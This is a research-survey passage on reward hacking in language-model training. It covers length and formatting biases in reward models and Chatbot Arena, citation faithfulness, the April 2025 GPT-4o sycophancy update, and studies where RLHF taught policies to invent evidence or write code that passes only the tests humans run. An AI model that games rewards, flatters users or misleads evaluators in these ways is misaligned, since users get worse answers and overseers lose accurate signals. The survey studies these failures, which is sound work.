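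The differences between the highest and lowest figures are far too large to be sampling error. The smallest Skywork model rewarded the extra citations slightly more than half the time, while the smaller InternLM2 model almost never did. A model that handles one flaw well doesn't necessarily handle the other well, and model size is a poor predictor of how well it handles either.

The direction of the length effect also varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model picked the correct solution over a wrong one much more often when the correct one was expanded. Several newer models picked it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for long answers.

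*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduces software for examining reward models and tries it on a Skywork model and ArmoRM. It reports similar reversals for confidence and formatting, with Skywork scoring confident and formatted answers lower than plain ones and ArmoRM scoring them higher. Each test used only two pairs of answers (three for length), and Nadaf treats the results as indicative only.

The result for Skywork and formatting is doubtful. Skywork was also one of the four models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which scored the structured version higher in an average of 89.5% of about 95 pairs. For the average to be that high, Skywork must have done so in at least 58% of pairs. The two tests may have used different kinds of formatting, but the larger one deserves more weight. The result for ArmoRM and confidence is easier to believe, because Leng and colleagues also found that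 ArmoRM favours high confidence ratings.

The effect of a hedge, a longer answer or an extra citation on the score therefore has to be measured for each evaluator, on the kind of question used in the training run. A general list of features that raise reward model scores would be wrong in some of these cases, where the feature lowers the score.

Measuring features one by one may miss part of the problem. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. For pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher, Liu and colleagues averaged the change in these numbers from the good answer to the flawed one. They call this average a hacking direction. They also computed a style direction by comparing the longest quarter of good answers with the shortest.

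The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so most of the hacking direction lies outside the style direction. Making the score ignore only the style direction did not help on the flaws that each model handled worst. Ignoring only the rest of the hacking direction raised the share of correct choices by about 5 percentage points, and ignoring the full direction raised it by about 17. The researchers conclude that style and the specific flaw work together. This is plausible, but the measure counts pairs whose order flips, and two score changes that are each too small to flip a pair can flip it when added together.

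### Features that are easy to read

The training data did not explain the length result, so it is unclear why a reward model would rely on a feature more than its usefulness justifies. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

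They generated data in which one feature matched the label 90% of the time and another matched it less often but was stronger in the input. Networks relied on the stronger feature more than the best possible classifier would, which weights each feature by its reliability. This happened, for example, when the stronger feature was 64 times as strong and matched the label 85% of the time. When the difference in strength was large enough, networks relied on the stronger feature more than on the more reliable one. Linear models had almost none of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it. An image network showed the same bias when the less reliable of two coloured shapes was larger.

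Reward models are deep nonlinear networks, and they can probably detect an answer's length or the presence of a list more easily than they can check a claim about starch, which requires knowledge. We might therefore expect them to overweight surface features even when the data contain enough information to judge content. However, none of these experiments used text or reward models, and different features may be easy to extract for a network pretrained on a large amount of text.

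The two properties are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. An accidental correlation can also create a new sensitivity. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to favour politer answers, which happened to contain 37% more hedges. The correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

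A feature that is easy for an evaluator to detect may be hard for a policy to produce. For example, a judge with an answer key can check a number at a glance, but the policy has to solve the problem to get it. Length, lists and stock phrases are easy both to detect and to produce, so evaluators may overweight the same features that policies can easily change. If so, finding that policies exploit easily changed features would not be enough to support the proposal, because one might have predicted the same features from the weight the evaluator gives them.

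## What users' choices on live systems reveal

On live systems, people ask their own questions and choose between two complete answers, which usually differ in many ways at once. In tests with edited answers, researchers choose the questions and try to change one feature at a time. Developers use people's choices on live systems to rank and train models, so it matters which features influence these choices. Researchers estimate each feature's effect on people's choices from thousands of votes.

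### How a regression separates style from strength

Chatbot Arena shows each user answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. Its operators rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a strength much as a reward model gives each answer a score. LMSYS, the research group that first ran the site, later added style to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

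log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature. For length, z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled to make the features comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token gap count for more between short answers (20 and 40 tokens) than between long ones (500 and 520). The regression finds the strengths and the weights γ that best fit the votes.

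Suppose one model wins 60% of its comparisons with another, and its answers are always longer by one unit of z. A 60% win rate is log-odds of about 0.41. If the weight on length is 0.25, subtracting the effect of length leaves 0.16, so the model would win only 54% of the time with answers of equal length.

Because each model has its own strength term, a model that is both good and verbose doesn't by itself raise the weight on length. That weight comes largely from comparisons in which the difference in length was unusual for that pair of models. But, as LMSYS notes, writing out the working on a reasoning question may make an answer both longer and better, so the weight on length can include some credit for the working.

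Even a perfect estimate would describe what wins votes, not quality. A user who asks why bread goes stale probably doesn't know, and may well accept the incorrect answer that it simply dries out. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

### Length, formatting and tone on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS controlled for length and for Markdown lists, headers and bold text. In April 2025 the site's operators, by then called LMArena, published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which gives new weights from a regression that also included emoji and tone.

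| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | 2025, with emoji and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length has by far the largest weight. If the regression measures length in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against an otherwise similar answer from an equally strong model. The weight on lists falls by almost three-quarters once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

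Small weights can still change a ranking when many models have similar scores. With all four features controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The 2025 adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

LMArena had a Gemini model label the tone of the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons, but this figure doesn't control for anything else, and LMArena cautions that positive answers may also tend to be better. The number of emoji made almost no difference in the regression.

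These weights reflect differences between answers from different models, not among one policy's answers to the same prompt, so they don't show which feature a policy would exploit in training. If one policy's answers varied in the same proportions, and the weights were causal, a lightly trained policy would gain about 65 times as much from length as from lists, which is the square of the ratio between their weights. A policy that always writes answers of about the same length but uses lists in half of them would gain much less from length than that.

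The platform, now called Arena, reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its operators still add terms to the regression to correct for biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they added two in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats, where users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. A competing ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

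Votes are also used to build automatic evaluators. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has ranked some models since July 2026 using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. These reward models could learn the users' preference for length too, unless their developers correct for it.

### Citations in Search Arena

Users can see an answer's length, formatting and number of citations at a glance, but checking whether the citations support the text takes longer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of citations and their support for the text affect votes on a version of Chatbot Arena where every model can search the web. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, they collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models. The platform had 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked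 for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

They added rescaled differences in each feature to the Bradley–Terry formula, as LMSYS had done. The weights were 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations, and both varied with the type of question. The weight on length was less than half as large for factual questions, and the number of citations had no significant effect when users wanted guidance on a task. Users also favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because many questions concerned recent events.

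To test whether users favour citations that support the text, the researchers split each answer in about 800 conversations into claims and the pages cited for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and people checked some of the labels. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, possibly because users noticed some of them or because the sample was too small to measure their effect.

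Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. This is plausible, since checking a citation means opening the page, and some of the irrelevant pages were on related topics. But the two weights are for rescaled differences, so they don't show that one irrelevant citation is worth almost as much as one supporting citation. The regression also doesn't seem to have controlled for length. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to contain more citations of both kinds, which would give both a positive weight even if users only cared about length. The fall in the weight on lists shows how large such an effect can be.

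The researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational and do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some disagreement is reasonable because only the user knows why they asked the question.

### Raters who preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) later reached a different result in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They examined two existing collections of comparisons between answers to scientific questions, SciArena and ResearchQA. They estimated how much an answer's chance of winning changes when the difference between the two answers in one feature rises by one standard deviation and the other measured features stay the same.

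| | Search Arena | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Members of the public | 102 researchers | 31 annotators with doctoral-level expertise |
| Comparisons | 12,652 (about 800 conversations with support labels) | 12,249 | 169 |
| Models | 13 | 23 | 2 |
| Effect of more citations | Weight of +0.209 | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Effect of more diverse citations | Not estimated | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
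| Effect of mismatches with the reference list | Not estimated | Not estimated | −10.1 points |
| Effect of length | Weight of +0.334 | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

The studies conflict partly because they counted different things. Hou and colleagues measure diversity as the entropy of an answer's citations, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one source eight times scores 0, one that cites four sources twice each scores 2, and one that cites eight sources once each scores 3. If diversity stays the same, an answer with more citations mostly repeats sources it has already cited, so the penalty on count is largely a penalty on repetition. Search Arena's overall count seems to be the number of sources, so it also captures some of what Hou and colleagues call diversity.

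This can't explain the whole difference. The analysis of irrelevant citations in Search Arena counted claims, so it included repeated citations. In SciArena, the penalty for citation count was about twice the bonus for diversity, so adding new sources wouldn't necessarily have helped an answer.

The controls probably matter too. Hou and colleagues controlled for answer length and a measure of how much content each answer had that the other lacked, and both models in each pair worked from the same retrieved documents. In Search Arena, the models did their own searching, so an answer with many citations may have won because its search had found more useful material. Even there, reasoning models generally did well while citing fewer sources than similar models without reasoning.

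The raters and their questions also differed. The scientists had access to the cited sources and may have been better able to judge whether a citation was needed. What people want cited also depends on the subject. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences more needed a citation, and participants chose medical sentences most often. No study has varied the raters, questions and controls separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

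The large effects from ResearchQA deserve less weight than the small ones from SciArena. The 95% interval for the penalty on count runs from −12.9 to −0.05 points, so it barely excludes zero. Every pair compared the same two models, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If the better model also cited more varied sources, some of its general advantage would appear as an effect of diversity. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that all their results are correlations.

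They also had four language models judge the same pairs, without access to the cited sources. All four favoured diverse citations in SciArena, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, but in ResearchQA none significantly penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list, although people did. The researchers then edited the reference lists but not the text. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the links so that they led to the wrong works made the judges only 2 to 4 points less likely to prefer it, and the effect was significant for just two of them. Training a policy on these judges would therefore reward it more for making its references look right than for making the links lead to the right works.

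### How often citations fail to support the text

Rewarding citations would do little harm if nearly every citation supported its claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how often citations do this in 112,000 answers that ten models with web search gave to 11,200 Stack Exchange questions. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o-mini compare 761,495 citations with the sentences they were meant to support.

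In 30.6% of cases, the sentence did not faithfully reflect the cited page. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model, and most failures were complete rather than partial. In addition, 27.1% of citations led to an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. A low rate of one fault did not mean a low rate of the other. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable types of source in 30.1% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in only 8.0% but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources.

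The number of citations in an answer only weakly predicted how well they supported the text. In answers with up to five citations, 33.7% of the citations misrepresented the source, compared with 28.2% in answers with more than twenty. The longer lists still contained more bad citations in total. Depending on the model, between 71% and 96% of answers had at least one faulty citation, including unsuitable sources and pages whose purpose did not fit the question.

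GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on samples of 200 citations. The pages that the researchers could not download create more uncertainty. These were more than 40% of the total and included many forums, so the researchers argue that the true failure rates are higher. This makes sense for unsuitable sources, but a model can describe a forum post as faithfully as any other page, so the 30.6% could be too high or too low.

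Unlike votes, the audit measures at least one aspect of a cited answer's quality. It did not collect votes on the same answers, so it can't show how many users chose an answer because of a citation that failed to support it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had added users' reactions to the reward used to train the update. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

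OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, it described the training. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of users and more recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

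An invented example shows how changing the mix of rewards can have this effect. Suppose answers that agree with a user's mistake score one point lower on the main signal than answers that correct it, and one point higher on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 70% of the reward and user ratings for the rest, agreeing answers score 0.4 points lower overall. If the main signal counts for 40%, they score 0.2 points higher. Neither signal has changed, but under the covariance account of sycophancy, weak training would now make agreement more common.

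OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users, and their reactions compared well with those of other users. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one partly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

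OpenAI's update gives stronger evidence than the regressions do that users' approval can mislead training, because OpenAI changed the reward and the model's behaviour changed too. But the update combined several changes, so it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested that signal's effect directly.

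The episode also can't show whether the model became more agreeable because agreement was easy to change. OpenAI did not publish how often the earlier version agreed with users' mistakes, how much weight the new signal had, or how much the model changed during training. A strong reward for agreement could have produced the same result even if agreement had been fairly hard to change.

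## Training runs that recorded which features changed

Unlike outside observers of the GPT-4o update, research teams that train their own, smaller policies can measure both how heavily the evaluator weights a feature and how much that feature changes. Most of the teams described here knew roughly how strongly the evaluator favoured a feature, and several checked whether quality rose with it, but very few measured how easily the policy could change the feature.

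### Length in early RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets, with a separate reward model for each. WebGPT has general questions with human preferences, Stack has technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD has conversations for which a language model was told to write better and worse replies.

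To separate the effect of length from other improvements, researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared each group's scores before and after training. If a policy had learned only to write longer answers, the scores within each group would stay the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
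| Share of the reward gain not due to longer answers | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, rewarded for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the shift to longer answers accounts for 98% of the gain. Some of this may come from added information rather than padding, since the method counts both as effects of length. On Stack, more of the gain came from other features, probably in part because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

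In the length-only run, the reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. The policy still did about as well against the starting model as the policies trained with a real reward model. The judges were OpenAI models rather than humans, and they may favour long answers. But length can't fully explain the result, because on RLCD the policy trained for length won 64% of comparisons with answers averaging 98 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won 52% with an average of 117 tokens.

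The KL penalty seems to have mattered, because without it the policy trained for length on RLCD averaged 163 tokens and won only 51% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy lengthened its answers with more description instead. The easiest way to change a feature may therefore depend on the penalty, and some ways of changing the feature improve the answer.

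The study found correlations between length and reward of 0.55 to 0.72, which are a rough guide to how much weight the evaluator gave length. It did not measure how easily the policy could change length compared with other features. When the KL penalty was tripled, longer answers still accounted for more than 80% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

Reward models have changed since then, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer ones score expanded solutions lower. Training still often makes answers longer, however, including in 2026 experiments that used a checklist as the reward.

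### A small bias towards lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) controlled the evaluator's preference directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed all comparisons containing lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a list.

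The reward model trained on the cleaned data chose the list in 51% of pairs. With 0.7% list-favouring data, it chose the list in 77.5%. Most of the increase came from the first 0.14%, at most about 100 comparisons, which raised the figure to 71.5%. A preference this strong could easily arise by accident in a dataset of tens of thousands of comparisons.

The researchers trained the policies using reward models with more biased data, in which list-favouring pairs made up 1.4%. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning step. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and DPO used the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The starting model already used many lists and a lot of bold text, and training increased both.

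The reward model trained on the cleaned data also led the policy to use more formatting, although it was almost neutral about lists. The covariance formula is consistent with this if the policy's answers with lists also tended to have another feature that the reward model scored highly, such as greater length. Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

They then started from a model that tended to use less formatting and compared training methods that used the same number of reward model queries. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did. The first of the repeated rounds used 20,000 prompts and produced about as much formatting as the single round did with 60,000, and later rounds added more. Methods that keep sampling from the model during training can build on a feature as it becomes more common.

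Zhang and colleagues argue that format is easier to manipulate than quality, but they measured only the evaluator's preference and the resulting formatting, and did not show that the extra lists made answers worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues later found that people favoured structured answers about as often as reward models did, so readers may want some of those lists.

### Approval without correctness

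*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known correct answers to test whether training improves answers or only makes them more convincing. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's choice and its argument. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests.

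Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming. People also accepted more wrong answers. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. It rose by 18.3 points on programming.

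For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs. This reward helps explain why the trained policy wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed the tests people thought to run. On the reading task, the policy selected or invented evidence for wrong answers.

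These exploits are harder to produce than a list or a stock phrase, because a persuasive false argument has to fit the passage and a program has to work on simple inputs. They may still be easier to produce than correct output, but the study didn't measure that. It measured correctness carefully and used the evaluators' feedback to describe how the arguments and programs changed, but it didn't estimate how much each change affected approval.

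Later work has tried to make labels more reliable. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) simulated labellers who prefer undetected lies and used a lie detector to send suspicious answers to better labellers. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of undetected deceptive answers after training was 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model.

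### Checklists as rewards

In rubric-based training, each question has a list of weighted criteria, a language model marks each one as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models checked the grades but did not affect the training.

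Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

Exploitation was spread almost evenly over three kinds of grading error. In 36.0% of the wrongly credited cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion for the stale-bread question might require the answer to explain that starch recrystallises and that bread can go stale without losing moisture, and a lenient grader might accept an answer that mentions only starch. In another 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point.

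The proportions of each kind of error hardly changed during training or between graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many errors. If the policy had learned to rely on one especially easy trick, we would expect that kind of error to become a larger share of the total. The results fit better with a policy that adds relevant-looking material and gains points wherever the grader is lenient.

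The stronger grader did not solve the problem, because the checklists were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of faults. After medical training with the stronger grader, the three checkers chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

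Answers also became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Singhal and colleagues found a similar growth in length, but the evidence of a loss in quality is clearer here, though it comes from AI judges and one training run per setting. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the checklist's weights and the change in quality, but not how easily the policy could add material compared with checking facts.

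### A search system that learned to hedge

Like the checklists, a search system at TikTok rewarded policies for including more, so hedging increased the reward. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries using the last video the user watched. For example, if someone searches for "starter" after watching a video about sourdough, the model might write "sourdough starter for beginners".

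No one can say which rewrite is correct, so the team used the search engine's own relevance model to score them. The main part of the reward was a ratio:

relevance to videos that users clicked / relevance to videos that users ignored

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer over the weeks while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add hedging clauses listing several things the user might mean, such as "sourdough starter recipe, or how to feed or buy one" in the invented example. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to texts that shared more words with a video. Clicked videos usually covered more of the possible meanings than ignored ones, so the extra words raised the ratio's numerator and left its denominator almost unchanged.

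The 30-token limit on rewrites hid part of the problem. The relevance model scored only the text within the limit, so running past it did not lower a rewrite's score. When the team later used a week of data to retrain the rewriting model without a length penalty, 82% of its rewrites hit the limit.

A version trained on the same data with a mild length penalty scored higher, even on relevance to clicked videos. Long rewrites were therefore not the best way to earn the reward. The model may have learned to produce them first because they were easier to produce than better rewrites, but the team didn't measure this. The team found the hedges by reading rewrites and did not report how often they appeared.

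The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to confident answers, so training on them should discourage hedging. Hedging in a search query is different because it adds alternatives instead of admitting doubt. Even for answers, whether a confident tone is rewarded depends on the evaluator. When Zhang and colleagues compared answers with and without an affirmative tone, GPT-4 Turbo chose the affirmative version 89% of the time and the reward model ArmoRM only 29%. A policy could probably adopt either tone easily, so knowing that tone is easy to change isn't enough to predict which one training will produce.

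### Equal rewards for different phrases and formats

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave four output features the same reward so they could compare them fairly. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The researchers used GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a separate policy for each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. One judge scored each answer against a checklist, and a second judge added 0.5 points if the answer had the chosen feature.

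The researchers also asked the original model to produce each feature and recorded how often it succeeded. For each run with hacking, they estimated the step at which it began from the gap between the two scores and how common the feature was in high-scoring answers.

| Feature | Success when asked | Hacking began on instruction tasks | Hacking began on health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 100% | Step 116 (odds ratio 1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) |
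| Blessings | 99% | Did not occur | Step 68 (1.02) |
| Self-praise | 95% | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) |
| Format | 66% | Step 301 (0.86) | Did not occur |

The bonus was the same in every run, so its size can't explain why some features took much longer to spread. The model's success rate at producing each feature on request doesn't explain the order either. It could praise itself in 95% of attempts and produce the format in only 66%, but it exploited self-praise later. Training can reward a feature only when the policy writes it, and the success rate doesn't measure how often the policy does so without being asked.

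The odds ratio predicts the order better. It compares how common a feature was in answers that did the task well during the first 60 training steps with how common it was in the other answers from those steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature appeared more often in good answers. On both datasets, features with higher ratios took off earlier. The covariance formula predicts this, because a feature that tends to appear in good answers is reinforced by their reward as well as by its own bonus.

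Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and the researchers measured the ratio after training had begun. They suggest that the two features that never spread were too rare in those settings, which would fit the argument about propensity. They did not test this by comparing how often the original model produced each feature on its own.

Difficulty seems to have mattered more once hacking had begun. Most features then spread quickly, but the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers. Doubling the bonus or reducing it to 0.3 made little difference, perhaps partly because GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group of answers. The researchers attribute the slow spread to the format's 66% success rate. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one feature in one set of tasks.

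They also tested quality separately. On an instruction-following benchmark, the original model scored 31.7, the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the three policies that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On health questions, the policies that exploited specific words or blessings improved on the original model, but less than the policy trained without a bonus, while the policy that praised itself did worse than the original model.

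This experiment comes closest to measuring all three quantities. The researchers set the evaluator's weight, measured how reliably the model could produce each feature, and checked quality after training, but they did not test how changing each feature alone affected quality.

### A habit that grew under random rewards

The possible role of propensity is clearest in an experiment where the reward carried no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Such training normally rewards an answer if a program finds it correct. In one run, they instead rewarded answers at random, with a probability of 50%. After 300 steps, accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training that rewarded correct answers.

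The original model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Training with random rewards raised this to as much as 95.6%. Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code before training, and training did not lead them to write it regularly. Random rewards also either barely improved their accuracy or lowered it.

Writing code helped some models but not others. Forcing responses to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points but lowered that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points. The link between a feature and quality can therefore depend on the policy as well as the question.

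#### Why a random reward can have a direction

A random reward has zero expected covariance with any feature, so the formula for weak optimisation predicts no systematic change. Shao and colleagues attribute the change they observed to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, rewards can't raise it further, but penalties can still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the reverse applies. A token that starts with a probability of 0.1 can reach both limits, at 0.12 and 0.08. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can affect that token, and it blocks only further decreases. On average, random rewards therefore make tokens that are already very likely even more likely.

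The researchers removed clipping in three ways, and the runs did not reproduce the steady rise in code and accuracy within 650 steps. However, results without clipping varied considerably between random seeds, and accuracy sometimes rose or fell by chance.

#### What later work disputes

Most of the criticism concerns accuracy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It could not complete any problem this way on a newer test. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data, correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

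They also found that part of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the test's prompt format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a related concern about low starting scores and put *Spurious Rewards* first on their list of papers to check.

Other studies support parts of both accounts. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training on incorrect rewards brought out memorised answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replied that contamination had appeared only in test sets and that its own training questions were probably clean. This doesn't answer the main objection, because leaked test questions are enough to inflate test scores. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) adds a third explanation, that stronger models improve under random rewards whether or not they have seen the test. It leaves the question open because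 the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

The February 2026 revision of the *Spurious Rewards* abstract warns that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly distinguishes getting better at returning an answer from getting better at solving new problems.

#### Does a common habit count as cheap?

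The criticism casts little doubt on the increase in code, because the researchers counted code directly. But it may affect the explanation for that increase. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped using code when the researchers retold familiar problems as different stories, so its use of code may depend partly on having seen the problems before.

The result fits the idea that increasing a feature takes less KL divergence when the feature is already common. Raising code use from 65% to 95.6% takes at least 0.28 nats, while reaching the same level from 1% would take at least 4.2 nats. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that a policy cannot exploit a loophole if it is too weak to produce the loophole's trigger.

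The random reward did not depend on whether an answer used code, so the policy was not exploiting an evaluator's preference. If clipping caused the increase in code use, the result concerns a bias in the training algorithm. That bias favours whatever is already most likely, whereas the covariance formula predicts the fastest change for features that appear in about half of answers. Common habits also don't always become more common. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards had no significant effect on how often Qwen2.5-7B used code on logic puzzles, while correct rewards reduced its use.

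A run in *Spurious Rewards* tests more directly how easily an output feature changes. The researchers rewarded any answer containing the word "python", correct or not, and within 20 steps Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its answers. Showing that the model's propensity to write code made this change easy would require evidence that the same reward works more slowly on a model that is equally able to write code but rarely does.

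## Training runs that penalised a feature or tied it to correctness

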